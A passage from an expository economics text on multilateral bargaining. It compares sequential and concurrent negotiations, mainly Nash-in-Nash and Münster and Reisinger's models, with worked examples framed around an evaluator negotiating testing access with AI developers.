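In one example, a deal with a venue called Red has a joint value of 2 after costs, and a deal with a venue called White has a joint value of 0.5. Deals with both are together worth only 0.5, because the extra traffic relief doesn't cover the cost of a second installation. If Red were the only venue, Red and the operator would get 1 each. If the operator instead talks to Red first and White second, it has no reason to sign with White once Red has signed. But if Red refuses, the operator can sign with White and get half of 0.5, which is 0.25. The gain from agreeing with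 Red is therefore 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, and Red gets half of that, 0.875, instead of 1. The operator gets 1.125 because it could have signed with White, even though White ends up with no deal and no payment.

This only works if the operator talks to White second. If it talks to White first, they don't sign a deal, because the operator expects 1 from Red and a deal with White would spoil that. The operator then has no fallback when it negotiates with Red, so it gets 1. Concurrent talks in which only Red signs give the same result, because the standard model takes White's lack of a deal as given. The operator does best in sequential talks here, even though the venues are substitutes. The earlier preference for concurrent talks with substitutes holds when all the partners sign. A central party with a useful backup may want to negotiate with that backup later.

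The backup has to be a partner the central party would actually sign with, because otherwise nobody would believe a threat to turn to it. In the longer version of *Cooperative Wi-Fi Deployment*, Yu, Cheung and Huang (2016) proved that a venue whose deal would lose value even on its own has no effect on the operator's payoff, wherever it stands in the sequence.

The 2016 paper also has an example in which the order determines who gets the deal. Red is worth 1 alone, White is worth 1.5 alone, and both together are worth 0.5. If the operator talks to Red first, it can expect 0.75 from White should Red refuse. A deal with Red is worth 1, which is 0.25 more, so they sign and split the difference. Red gets 0.125 and the operator gets 0.875. If the operator talks to White first, they sign, and White gets 0.5 and the operator gets 1. Talking to Red first leads the operator to sign with the less valuable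 partner and lowers its own payoff. Gao and colleagues found that the order made no difference to the operator, but their model has no installation cost of this kind, and every owner in it signs.

With such costs, the operator can gain by choosing a good sequence. Yu and colleagues recommend starting with the venues whose deals add value whatever else the operator has signed, in any order. Venues whose deals would always lose value can come last, and the operator has to work out the best order for the rest. In simulations, the best sequence raised the operator's payoff by up to 45.3% over the worst one and by up to 14.8% over a random one. In the slides from 2015, the average improvements with five venues were 17% over the worst sequence and 8% over a random one. All of these figures come from simulations, which assume that the operator knows what every deal is worth to everyone.

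Going early is also a less reliable advantage for the partners. Yu and colleagues proved that a venue always gains by moving earlier in the sequence if the venues are identical, but can lose if they differ.

### The standard model of concurrent talks

The results for concurrent talks all depend on the assumption that the other deals stay as they are when one negotiation fails. The economists Horn and Wolinsky introduced this approach in 1988, and it is now known as Nash-in-Nash bargaining. Each pair divides its gain by Nash's rule, taking all the other agreements as given, and the prices have to be consistent across pairs. The name combines Nash's rule for dividing a gain with Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In the example with 10 and 16, prices of 3 and 3 are a Nash-in-Nash solution because Nash's rule gives each pair a price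 of 3 if the other pair has signed.

The US Federal Communications Commission used a model similar to this one to analyse the merger of Comcast and NBC, according to Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014), in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining*. Economists have also applied this model to hospital mergers, where the argument resembles the one about groups of Wi-Fi owners. Losing several hospitals at once harms an insurer more than the combined harm of losing each one separately, so merged hospitals can charge more.

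Early justifications for the model assumed that a firm sends a different representative to each set of talks, and that the representatives cannot communicate until their own talks have ended. The representative dealing with A therefore cannot tell the one dealing with B that A has refused. This could reasonably describe some large organisations, but a small evaluator may well send the same two people to every meeting. Collard-Wexler and colleagues call the explanation unsatisfying because a firm would normally use information from one negotiation in another.

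The same prices can be derived from a game in which each firm can coordinate all its talks. In each period, the firms on one side of the market make private offers to those on the other side, who accept or reject them. The roles reverse in the next period. At the end of each period, all the firms learn which deals the others made and on what terms. Firms earn profits from the deals they already have, and they value money less the later it comes, so they lose by waiting.

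Suppose the evaluator in the example with 10 and 16 makes offers to A and B, and only A refuses. B signs and the evaluator pays B's price, so in the next period only A's deal is open, and it adds 6. A and the evaluator then take turns making offers over that 6. If they are equally patient and the time between offers is very short, they divide it about equally, so A can't get much more than 3 by holding out. A's refusal here causes only a short delay, during which B's deal is already in force, whereas in the sequential examples A's refusal is final and comes before B has agreed a price. The terms therefore depend as much on when a refusal happens and whether it is final as on how many negotiations are under way at once.

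Because offers are private, the game also needs an assumption about how a firm interprets an unexpected one. If A receives a surprisingly low offer, it could suspect that the evaluator has made B an unusual offer too, and that its own access is therefore worth more or less. Collard-Wexler and colleagues rule this out by assuming passive beliefs, meaning that a firm that gets a surprising offer still believes the offers it cannot see are the expected ones. If A were offered 1 instead of 3, it would still assume that B was signing for 3, so it would still value its own deal at an extra 6 and refuse. Economists often make this assumption, but Collard-Wexler and colleagues acknowledge that other beliefs may lead to different results.

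If the deals are complements, with one alone worth 6 and both together worth 16, each deal adds 10 when the other is already in place. These two additions total 20, more than the 16 that both deals are worth. Collard-Wexler and colleagues show that the simplest form of their equilibrium then breaks down, because when the partners make the offers, the central party would rather reject both than accept both. A modified equilibrium exists, with prices that still approach 5 each as the time between offers shrinks. The central party gains at those prices, since it keeps 16 − 5 − 5 = 6.

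When a central party needs all of its partners, Nash-in-Nash, the standard prediction for concurrent talks, can give terms that the party would refuse. Collard-Wexler and colleagues describe a car manufacturer that earns 1 with parts from all three of its suppliers and nothing with fewer. Each supplier's deal adds 1 once the other two are in place, so Nash-in-Nash gives each supplier 0.5. The manufacturer would refuse, because it would have to pay 1.5 for parts that earn it 1. If it instead bargains with the suppliers in sequence and each deal is binding, the last supplier gets 0.5, the one before it 0.25 and the first 0.125, which leaves 0.125 for the manufacturer. A central party that needs every partner therefore has a further reason to avoid concurrent talks, or at least to doubt the standard prediction about them.

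Froeb, Mares and Tschantz (2019), in *Modeling Bargaining Competition*, object to Nash-in-Nash even where its prices are affordable. They argue that, under Nash-in-Nash, a party with several negotiations behaves as if it were bargaining against itself. In the example with 10 and 16, the evaluator treats B's price as settled while it talks to A, and A's price as settled while it talks to B, even though it conducts both negotiations and could consider how each price affects the other. They propose an alternative in which firms recognise how each bargain affects the final division of the profits.

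Their other objection is that the Nash-in-Nash result depends on who earns the profit. In a variation on the same example, the developers earn the money instead of the evaluator. Each earns 8 if both sign, or 10 if it signs alone, so the joint value is still 16 with both developers and 10 with one. But A now earns 8 by signing, and the evaluator loses nothing because its payment from B is fixed, so A and the evaluator divide 8 rather than 6. Each developer ends with 4 and the evaluator with 8, instead of 3 and 10. If the parties can freely pay one another, it's hard to see why it should matter so much who receives the money first.

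The game of Collard-Wexler and colleagues answers part of the first objection. It lets a firm plan all its negotiations together and still leads to Nash-in-Nash prices when the deals are substitutes, because the other deals become final before a rejected offer comes up again. *Simultaneous Nash Bargaining with Consistent Beliefs* (Burguet and Caminal, 2012) takes another approach for three parties, requiring predictions about the different two-party talks to be consistent with one another. The size of any order effect depends on the model. In the example with 10 and 16, A's extra 1 from going first depends on B still accepting 3 in concurrent talks after A has refused. If B heard of the refusal before signing and held out for 5, A would have the same leverage in concurrent talks as when it goes first.

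## What changes when one deal helps or harms the other partners?

When partners care whether the others sign, the central party's preference between the two procedures can reverse. In the earlier case where the developers earn the money instead of the evaluator, each earns 10 if it signs alone and 8 if both sign. Concurrent talks gave the evaluator 8. In sequential talks, the evaluator would get 5 from the second developer if the first had refused, but only 4 if the first had signed. The first developer's signature brings in 8 but costs the evaluator 1 later, which leaves the two of them 7 to split equally. The evaluator ends with 5 + 3.5 = 8.5, so it does better in sequential talks, whereas it did better in concurrent talks when it earned the money itself.

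Here the loss from overlapping deals falls on the other developer. Each signature lowers that developer's payoff by 2, which is a negative externality. An externality could also be positive, for instance if customers trusted a safety check more when several developers had passed it. Whether a positive or negative externality is more likely in AI testing is a separate question from how each affects the bargaining.

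### A strong partner and a weak one

Münster and Reisinger study a central party and two partners who are alike except for their bargaining power. Deals are binding, as before, and the first one cannot depend on what happens in the second negotiation. A partner who does not sign gets nothing, whatever the other partner does. In the simplest version of the model, each partner either signs or does not, and signing always benefits the two parties negotiating, so both partners sign whatever the order.

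Suppose the strong partner has a bargaining power of 0.8 and the weak partner 0.4. A deal is worth 10 to a partner who signs alone. If both sign, it is worth 10 + *e* to each, where *e* is the externality. The central party earns only what the partners pay it. If it bargains with the strong partner first, we can find its payoff by backward induction in three steps.

1. If the strong partner has signed, the weak partner's deal is worth 10 + *e*, and the central party gets 60% of that, or 6 + 0.6*e*.
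2. If the strong partner has refused, the weak partner's deal is worth 10, and the central party gets 6.
3. The gain from signing with the strong partner is therefore (10 + *e*) + (6 + 0.6*e*) − 6 = 10 + 1.6*e*. The central party gets its fallback of 6 plus 20% of this gain, which comes to 8 + 0.32*e*.

If the weak partner goes first, the central party can fall back on a deal with the strong partner alone, which gives it 20% of 10, or 2. The first deal adds a gain of 10 + 1.2*e*. The central party gets 60% of that gain on top of its fallback, so it ends with 8 + 0.72*e*. In concurrent talks, each partner expects the other to sign, so each deal is worth 10 + *e*. The central party gets 20% of that amount from the strong partner and 60% from the weak one, or 8 + 0.8*e*.

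| Externality | Order | Central party | Strong partner | Weak partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 5 | Strong first | 9.6 | 14.4 | 6 |
| *e* = 5 | Weak first | 11.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| *e* = 5 | At once | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| *e* = 0 | Any | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| *e* = −5 | Strong first | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| *e* = −5 | Weak first | 4.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| *e* = −5 | At once | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The joint value is 30 when *e* is 5, 20 when it is 0 and 10 when it is −5, whatever the order. Both partners sign in every case, so the order only changes how the parties divide the total. If the depth of the deals can vary, the order might also change the total.

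If each deal helps the other partner, the central party does best in concurrent talks and worst when it starts with the strong partner. If each deal harms the other partner, the ranking reverses. The partner who goes second again gets the same as in concurrent talks, so anything the central party gains by bargaining in sequence comes from the partner who goes first, and anything it loses goes to that partner. Both partners would like to go first when the deals help (*e* = 5), and neither would when they harm (*e* = −5).

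The difference again comes from the central party's fallback. Suppose *e* is 5 and the strong partner refuses. In sequential talks, the weak partner knows about the refusal, values its own deal at 10 and pays 6. In concurrent talks, it still expects the strong partner to sign, so it values its deal at 15 and pays 9. This raises the central party's fallback by 3, so the strong partner has to accept worse terms. When *e* is −5, the weak partner would pay 6 if it knew about the refusal but only 3 otherwise, so the central party wants the weak partner to know.

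In general, moving from sequential to concurrent talks changes the central party's payoff by:

first partner's power × (1 − second partner's power) × *e*

With the strong partner first and *e* = 5, this is 0.8 × 0.6 × 5 = 2.4, the difference between 9.6 and 12. However, concurrent talks have this advantage only if a weak partner pays 9 for a deal that turns out to be worth only 10 because the help it paid for never came. A partner would not do that if it heard of the refusal before signing or could make its payment depend on the other signature.

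When *e* = −5, two parties can also ignore the harm they do to a third. One deal alone creates a joint value of 10, and both together create the same, so the second deal adds nothing overall. The central party and the second partner sign it anyway because the loss falls on the first partner, who has already agreed its price. If the harm exceeded 6.25, the central party and the strong partner would do better not to sign when they bargained first, and the formulas above would no longer apply.

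### Which partner to approach first

The choice between starting with the strong or the weak partner depends on what Münster and Reisinger call the anticipated-externality effect. The first partner knows that a second deal will follow and how that deal will affect it. If the central party makes the first offer, it can charge the first partner for the expected help or must compensate it for the expected harm. If the partner makes the first offer, the central party gets only its fallback, which is what it would get from the other partner alone and so doesn't include the externality.

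Under the interpretation of bargaining power as the chance of making the offer, the central party makes the first offer 60% of the time when it starts with the weak partner, but only 20% of the time when it starts with the strong one. It therefore prefers to start with the weak partner if the externality is positive, since it is then more likely to collect the value of the help. If the externality is negative, starting with the strong partner protects it, because the strong partner usually makes the offer and bears the harm itself. The effect on the second partner reaches the central party only if it makes both offers, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 in either order. The difference between the two sequences is thus:

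(strong partner's power − weak partner's power) × *e*

This gives 0.4 × 5 = 2, the difference between 11.6 and 9.6. Münster and Reisinger note that if the partners had equal power and differed only in what they would have without a deal, the central party would be indifferent to the order.

Some negotiation handbooks advise reaching agreement with the easy parties first. Münster and Reisinger's yes-or-no result supports that advice when each agreement makes the others more valuable, but supports starting with the difficult parties when the agreements harm the other partners.

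Their result extends to any number of partners who differ only in power. The central party should go from the weakest partner to the strongest when externalities are positive, and from the strongest to the weakest when they are negative. For example, take three partners with powers of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, where a deal alone is worth 10 and each signature is worth 2 to every other signer. The central party gets about 21.9 if it starts with the weakest and 19.5 if it starts with the strongest. If each signature instead takes 2 away from every other signer, it gets 10.1 starting with the weakest and 12.5 starting with the strongest. The order matters because two signatures are still to come when the first partner bargains, and only one when the second does. If later signatures help the partner, the central party gains most from making the offer itself in the first negotiation, where it can charge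 for the most help. If they harm the partner, it loses most from making the offer there, because it has the most harm to compensate.

The rule becomes less reliable if the partners affect each other unequally. With equal power, the central party should start with the partner who gains more, or loses less, from the other's signature. It receives the effect on the first partner whenever it makes the first offer, but the effect on the second only when it makes both offers. With unequal power, the two considerations can conflict. Starting with the strong partner is better if:

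*q*(1 − *p*) × effect on the strong partner > *p*(1 − *q*) × effect on the weak partner

where *p* is the strong partner's power and *q* the weak partner's. With powers of 0.8 and 0.4, the multipliers are 0.08 and 0.48. If both effects are positive, the central party should still start with the weak partner unless the strong one benefits more than six times as much. For example, if the weak partner's signature is worth 5 to the strong partner, but the strong partner's signature is worth only 0.5 to the weak one, the central party gets 9.06 by starting with the strong partner and 8.9 by starting with the weak one. As the strong partner's power approaches 1, its own gain or loss hardly reaches the central party, and the best sequence depends only on how its deal affects the weak partner.

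All this assumes that the first deal does not depend on whether the second goes ahead. Münster and Reisinger also consider a first contract with two sets of terms, one that applies if the central party signs with the second partner and one that applies if it does not. The first partner can then agree to pay the central party a large sum if the second partner does not sign. The central party would lose nothing by failing to reach a deal with the second partner, so the second partner has to give up its entire gain to get one.

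If contracts can depend on later deals, the central party prefers to start with the weak partner even when the externality is negative, because the first partner is the only one it shares anything with. In the two-partner example with *e* = −2, it would get 10.4 by starting with the weak partner and 8 by starting with the strong one. With ordinary contracts, it would get about 6.6 by starting with the weak partner and 7.4 by starting with the strong one. Münster and Reisinger regard contracts that depend on later deals as rare and hard to enforce, though exclusive-dealing contracts are an exception in some markets. Their main results still hold if the first contract can only ban a second deal or leave the central party free to make one.

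### A union and two competing firms

Economists had already found a preference for sequential talks in wage bargaining. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger*, modelled how two competing firms bargain with their input suppliers. A union that supplies labour to both firms is one such supplier. Marshall and Merlo (1999), in *Pattern Bargaining*, analysed this kind of union and confirmed that it earns more by bargaining with the firms in sequence than with both at once.

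In the model, the union wants the largest possible total wage bill. Once wages are set, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. If a firm cannot agree with the union, it earns nothing and its rival becomes a monopolist. A firm that signs therefore harms its rival by staying in the market, but the rival benefits if the firm agrees to a higher wage, because that raises the firm's costs.

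Marshall and Merlo also consider pattern bargaining, which is common among American unions. The union settles with one firm and then makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer on the same terms. The table applies their model to two equally efficient firms that make the same product. Each unit of output requires one worker, and the market price is 100 minus total output.

| Procedure | First firm's wage | Second firm's wage | Union's wage bill | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
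|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 625 | 625 |
| In sequence | 30.5 | 27.7 | 1,372 | 495 | 625 |
| Pattern | 36 | 36 | 1,536 | 455 | 455 |

When a firm bargains in concurrent talks, it takes its rival's wage as given, so any increase in its wage puts it at a disadvantage in the market. In sequential talks, each increase of 1 in the first firm's wage raises the second firm's wage by 0.5. This shrinks the first firm's disadvantage, so it resists an increase less. Under pattern bargaining, the rival has to match the whole increase, and the union does better still.

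The result agrees with Münster and Reisinger's finding for negative externalities, but the mechanism is different. The union gains here because the first wage affects the second, which cannot happen in a model with lump-sum payments and yes-or-no decisions. The union's fallback would be about 938 under both sequential and concurrent bargaining, because if one firm refused, the other would become a monopolist paying a wage of 25. The comparison is therefore better evidence for sequential talks in one kind of market than for the anticipated-externality effect.

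Marshall and Merlo found that when one firm is more efficient than the other, the union still prefers sequential talks to concurrent ones and earns the same whichever firm it approaches first. With a pattern in wages, however, the union does better by targeting the more efficient firm, which is more willing to accept a high wage because the same wage does more damage to its less efficient rival. This fits the history of the American car industry, where Ford, General Motors and Chrysler were all targets at various times but the smaller American Motors never was. If the efficiency gap is wide, a common wage pushes the industry too far towards monopoly, so the union prefers a pattern that equalises labour costs.

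Knowing that two partners compete is not enough to predict whether the central party will choose concurrent or sequential talks. *Multilateral Bargaining and Downstream Competition* considers a manufacturer that supplies two competing retailers and can renegotiate with them later. The manufacturer prefers concurrent talks if the retailers charge similar prices, and sequential talks if their prices differ enough.

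### When deals also affect non-signers

So far we have assumed that a partner can escape the effects of the other deals by refusing to sign. That is reasonable for a shop that does not stock a product, but not for a firm whose competitors all obtain a better technology. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies how a central party can use such effects. In the paper's basic model, the central party has all the bargaining power. It publicly commits to an offer for each partner, and all the partners accept or reject at the same time.

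A partner accepts if the offer leaves it at least as well off as refusing alone while everyone else signs. The central party can therefore charge each partner up to the difference, and its payoff is:

joint value − the sum of what each partner would get by refusing alone

If the other deals do not affect a non-signer, the second term is fixed, and the central party does best by maximizing the joint value. If the deals harm non-signers, it can gain by making more or larger deals than would maximize the joint value, since each extra deal makes refusal less attractive. If the deals help non-signers, the central party makes too few. For example, a shareholder who keeps her shares while others sell to a capable new owner still benefits from the takeover, and such takeovers happen less often than they should. Segal proved these results for cases where the joint value depends only on the total amount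 of trade and all the partners trade in the same units, and gave a counterexample for other cases.

The central party can profit from the harm a non-signer would suffer even if every partner signs in equilibrium, because the prices still reflect what would have happened to any partner that refused.

One of Segal's applications is exclusive dealing, in which an established seller asks buyers to promise not to buy from a rival. Suppose there are three buyers, and the rival will enter the market only if at least two of them are free to buy from it. The seller earns 5 from each buyer if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, each free buyer gains 6 and the seller earns nothing from that buyer. Together, the seller and the buyers get 18 if nobody signs and the rival enters, but only 15 if the rival stays out. The seller can still get all three to sign without paying them, because a buyer who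 expects the other two to sign knows that refusing would not bring the rival in.

In concurrent talks, the buyers could also all refuse, each expecting the others to do the same. Segal mostly assumes that the partners settle on the outcome the central party prefers. Sequential talks don't need this assumption here, because if the first buyer refused, the seller could pay each of the other two 6 to sign and still keep 15 − 12 = 3. Refusing would not preserve competition, so the first buyer signs without payment. Similar reasoning applies to the second.

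This holds only if the seller can afford the payments. If it earned only 3.5 from each buyer, or 10.5 in total, it could not pay 12 after a first refusal, and the first buyer could hold out for 6. The seller would end with 4.5, compared with 10.5 if it negotiated with all the buyers at once and the talks ended in its favor. So bargaining in sequence can make the central party's threat credible, but it can also let the first partner block the plan.

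Münster and Reisinger also added effects on non-signers to their yes-or-no model. Let *d* be the effect of one partner's deal on the other if the other has not signed. The central party's payoff formulas from the earlier example still hold, with *e* − *d* in place of *e*. If each deal lowers a non-signer's payoff by 5 but does not affect a signer, *e* − *d* is 0 − (−5) = 5. The central party gets 9.6, 11.6 or 12, as if the deals helped signers by 5. In concurrent talks, the strong partner ends with 7 and the weak partner with 1, compared with 8 and 4 if the deals had no effect on anyone else. Neither partner suffers the loss of 5, but together they pay 4 more to avoid it.

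If a deal lowers the other partner's payoff by 5 whether or not that partner signs, *e* − *d* is zero. The order then makes no difference, and the central party gets 8 under every procedure. The weak partner ends with −1. It would be better off if nobody made a deal, but it would get −5 if it alone refused. The central party's preferred order therefore depends on whether signing protects a partner from the effects of the other deals or exposes it to them, and not just on whether those effects are harmful.

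Möller (2007), in *The timing of contracting with externalities*, allowed a central party with all the bargaining power to contract in sequence. According to Münster and Reisinger, he found that this party prefers sequential to simultaneous contracting only if the effects on non-signers are large enough. The yes-or-no formula cannot produce this condition, because it gives the central party the same payoff in every order when the partners have no bargaining power. Möller's result must therefore come from something the yes-or-no model leaves out, most likely that the size of a deal can vary.

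Segal's analysis suggests why size could matter. Suppose a supplier sells to two competing firms, and the market price is again 100 minus total output. With no production costs, their combined profit is highest when total output is 50, for instance 25 from each firm. The supplier can achieve this by publicly committing to both quantities at once. But if the first firm has already bought 25, the supplier and the second firm gain most by agreeing on 37.5 for the second firm, because the first firm bears part of the loss when the price falls from 50 to 37.5. The first firm expects this and pays less, so the supplier earns less by bargaining in sequence.

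In return, sequential talks let the central party respond to a refusal. When it makes all its offers publicly at once, a refusal does not change the size of the other deals. In a sequence, it can enlarge the later deals after a refusal, which leaves the partner who refused worse off if those deals harm non-signers. This advantage can outweigh the lost commitment only if the harm is large enough, which would account for Möller's condition. A central party that could make each deal depend on every partner's reply would not face this trade-off. Segal showed that it would offer the deals with the highest joint value and threaten any partner who refused with the worst outcome it could impose.

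## Does the order change how much access is given, or only who gains?

In the yes-or-no model, where every partner signs whatever the order, the joint value is fixed and the order only moves money between the parties. But testing access can also vary in depth, since a deal can cover more or fewer models, days and internal records. In Münster and Reisinger's general model, each pair chooses an amount as well as a payment, and the order can then change the amounts and therefore the joint value. The examples below treat depth as a single number, but the model's results also hold when each deal settles several terms.

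### Whose gain the first pair counts

Two bargainers who can pay each other freely will choose the depth of access that gives them the most to divide. In either order, the second pair takes the first deal as given, so it ignores how its choice helps or harms the first partner.

The first pair does have some reason to care about the second partner. If the first deal makes the second more valuable, the central party will collect part of the increase and can share that part with the first partner now. The first pair ignores the rest, which will go to the second partner. Münster and Reisinger call this the partial-surplus effect. The first pair counts 80% of the increase if the second partner's bargaining power is 0.2, but only 10% if it is 0.9.

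It follows that starting with the stronger partner gives at least as high a joint value as starting with the weaker one, provided that the partners are alike in everything but power. This is true whether the deals help or harm the other partner. Suppose the central party earns only what the partners pay it. The first pair then chooses the depth that maximises:

(1 − *q*) × joint value + *q* × first partner's payoff before payments

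where *q* is the second partner's power. A lower *q* puts more weight on the joint value, so it cannot lead the first pair to a depth with a lower joint value. Putting the weaker partner second makes *q* as low as possible. The first partner's own power doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects how the first pair divides its gain but not which depth is best for the pair.

### When deeper access for one helps the other

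Münster and Reisinger illustrate the effect with a supplier that sells to two retailers. The same arithmetic works for depth of access. Let *b* be the depth of the strong partner's deal and *c* the depth of the weak partner's. Before payments, the strong partner gets (1 − *b* + *kc*)*b* and the weak partner gets (1 − *c* + *kb*)*c*. The number *k* measures the externality; if it is positive, deeper access for one partner makes access more valuable to the other. The central party has no costs or benefits of its own. A partner who signs alone does best at a depth of 0.5, which is worth 0.25 to it, because beyond that the extra staff time and risk of leaks outweigh the added benefits.

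Take *k* = 0.5, with powers of 0.9 and 0.2. If the strong partner goes first, backward induction gives the terms in three steps.

1. Once *b* is fixed, the second pair chooses *c* = (1 + 0.5*b*) ÷ 2. This is worth *c*² to the weak partner before it pays.
2. The first pair maximises the strong partner's payoff plus 80% of the weak partner's. With *c* from the first step, this comes to 0.2 + 1.45*b* − 0.825*b*², which is highest at *b* = 0.879. The weak partner's depth is then 0.720.
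3. If the strong partner refused, the weak partner's deal would be worth 0.25 and the central party would get 80% of that, or 0.2. With the strong partner's signature, the first pair has 0.837 to divide, a gain of 0.637. The central party gets its fallback of 0.2 plus 10% of the gain, or 0.264.

The other rows of the table follow in the same way. In concurrent talks, each pair treats the other pair's depth of access as fixed and ignores the other partner's gain.

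| Procedure (*k* = 0.5) | Strong partner's depth | Weak partner's depth | Joint value | Central party | Strong partner | Weak partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong first | 0.879 | 0.720 | 0.941 | 0.264 | 0.573 | 0.104 |
| Weak first | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.913 | 0.399 | 0.420 | 0.094 |
| At once | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.089 |
| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |

All three procedures give too little access, because no negotiating pair counts the whole benefit to the other partner. Starting with the strong partner comes closest to the best outcome, but the central party does worst under that order. The central party does best in concurrent talks, though by less than 0.001 over starting with the weak partner, and concurrent talks produce the lowest joint value. The anticipated-externality effect, which favours starting with the weak partner when a deal with one partner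 helps the other, outweighs the partial-surplus effect here.

Both partners, by contrast, would like the strong partner to go first. If the strong partner could pay the central party 0.15 for that place, the central party would end with 0.414 and the strong partner with 0.423, and all three parties would be better off than under either alternative. The model has no such payment, since the central party picks the order before any bargaining starts. The central party's interest therefore conflicts with the group's partly because the parties cannot bargain over the order.

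When the externality is small, the order changes almost nothing except who gains. At *k* = 0.1, the joint values under the three procedures are 0.555, 0.554 and 0.554, but the central party gets 0.230 if it starts with the strong partner and 0.249 under either of the other two procedures. Near the best depth, a small error in depth reduces the joint value very little, whereas the central party's share changes in proportion to the externality.

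### When deeper access for one harms the other

When *k* = −0.5, deeper access for one partner makes access less valuable to the other. This might happen if two rival developers both wanted to advertise the most thorough outside testing.

| Procedure (*k* = −0.5) | Strong partner's depth | Weak partner's depth | Joint value | Central party | Strong partner | Weak partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
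| Strong first | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.326 | 0.209 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Weak first | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.317 | 0.146 | 0.141 | 0.030 |
| At once | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.032 |
| Best possible | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | | | |

When externalities are negative, the pairs tend to agree on too much access, because some of the harm falls on the partner who isn't part of that negotiation. Starting with the strong partner limits this excess most. The central party also prefers this order, and Münster and Reisinger prove that it never does better by starting with the weak partner. The strong partner gets only 0.083 by going first, compared with 0.141 by going second, so a developer with a lot of bargaining power would have reason to delay its talks.

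Concurrent talks rank second on joint value here and last at *k* = 0.5. The ranking of the two sequences holds in general, but it does not determine where concurrent talks fall.

The order can also determine whether the second partner gets any access deal, if the first contract can forbid the central party to sign with anyone else. In the example with *k* = −0.5, the first pair gets 0.25 with such a ban. If the strong partner goes first, the pair can get 0.292 without the ban, so it leaves the central party free to deal with the weak partner. If the weak partner goes first, the pair would get only 0.176 without the ban, because the strong partner would take most of the gain from the second deal. The pair therefore excludes the strong partner, and the joint value falls to 0.25.

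### When concurrent talks suit the central party

Münster and Reisinger find that the central party prefers concurrent talks if externalities are positive but small, assuming that neither deal changes its own costs or benefits from the other. As in the yes-or-no model, concurrent talks then strengthen the central party's fallback. But each pair ignores the other partner when it sets the depth, and the resulting loss grows with the externality.

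When the partners' powers are 0.9 and 0.2, concurrent talks are best for the central party until *k* reaches about 0.54. Beyond that, it does better by starting with the weak partner. If both partners have little power, a stronger positive externality can shift its preference from concurrent talks to starting with the weak partner, and then to starting with the strong one. With powers of 0.2 and 0.05 and *k* = 0.95, the central party gets 2.46 by starting with the strong partner, 2.42 by starting with the weak one and 1.59 in concurrent talks. It captures most of the joint value in this case, so an order that raises the total is usually good for it too.

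If externalities are negative and the same assumption about the central party's costs and benefits holds, the central party always does at least as well by negotiating with the strong partner first as by holding the talks concurrently.

The assumption matters, because a central party often has costs of its own. An evaluator with few staff, for example, finds each extra day of testing more expensive when it is already busy elsewhere. Suppose the partners do not affect each other at all (*k* = 0), but the evaluator bears a cost of (*b* + *c*)² ÷ 2. With powers of 0.9 and 0.2, the results are:

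| Procedure (staff costs, *k* = 0) | Strong partner's depth | Weak partner's depth | Joint value | Central party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong first | 0.268 | 0.244 | 0.2496 | 0.1432 |
| Weak first | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.2423 | 0.1427 |
| At once | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.2500 | 0.1469 |

Whichever partner negotiates first gets more access than is best for everyone. A deep first deal uses up staff time and makes the second deal less valuable, and the second partner bears part of that loss. Concurrent talks avoid this problem because each pair takes into account the full loss its deal causes the evaluator. They produce the best possible outcome and, in this case, are also best for the evaluator.

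This changes if the weak partner's power falls to 0.1. The evaluator then gets 0.159 by starting with the strong partner, compared with 0.156 in concurrent talks. If the strong partner refuses in sequential talks, the evaluator can use the spare staff time for a deeper deal with the weak partner. This option is worth more to the evaluator when the weak partner can claim less of the proceeds. In the standard model of concurrent talks, the weak partner's depth stays at 0.25 after a refusal.

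If each deal instead made the other more valuable to the central party, and the partners still did not affect each other, starting with the strong partner would always be at least as good for the central party as negotiating with both at once. With more than two partners who do not affect each other, the best sequence for the central party is from strongest to weakest, whether the deals compete for its resources or reinforce each other. But in the yes-or-no model, such interactions between deals give it no reason to prefer one sequence to another.

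Not every model of sequential bargaining shows an effect of order on amounts. In the Wi-Fi model of Gao and colleagues, the order changed only the payments.

### How a bad order can destroy most of the value

The losses in these examples are modest because depth varies smoothly and a slightly wrong depth is only slightly worse. Münster and Reisinger construct another example in which a single decision makes most of the difference. The partners invest in something they share, such as a common set of safety tests. Each can stay out, contribute a small amount (1) or contribute a large amount (2). Small contributions are free, and each participant's benefit depends on the total contributed.

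Suppose a total contribution of 1 is worth 1 to each participant, a total of 2 is worth 5, a total of 3 is worth 25 and a total of 4 is worth 26. Making a large contribution reduces the contributor's own payoff by 23. The best plan is for one partner to make a large contribution and the other a small one, which gives a joint value of 25 + 25 − 23 = 27.

The second partner always contributes little because the second pair ignores the benefit to the first partner, so the outcome depends on what the first partner contributes. This example again uses powers of 0.9 and 0.2.

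- **Strong first.** The first pair counts 80% of the weak partner's benefit. A large contribution is worth 25 − 23 + 0.8 × 25 = 22 to the pair, and a small one is worth 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. The strong partner makes the large contribution, and the joint value is 27.
- **Weak first.** The first pair counts 10% of the strong partner's benefit. A large contribution is now worth 25 − 23 + 0.1 × 25 = 4.5, and a small one is worth 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5. Both partners make small contributions, and the joint value is 10.

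The central party gets 2.92 if it starts with the strong partner and 4.42 if it starts with the weak one. It therefore starts with the weak partner, even though that order loses 63% of the possible value. Concurrent talks would not raise the joint value, because both contributions would again be small, but they would give the central party slightly more, 4.5.

The loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%. For instance, suppose totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 1, 2, 100 and 103 to each participant, a large contribution costs 98.5, and the strong partner's power rises to 0.998. The joint value is then 101.5 with the strong partner first and 4 with the weak partner first. The central party still starts with the weak partner because it gets 1.60 that way instead of 0.96. With the strong partner first, all of the extra value would go to the two partners, about four-fifths of it to the strong one.

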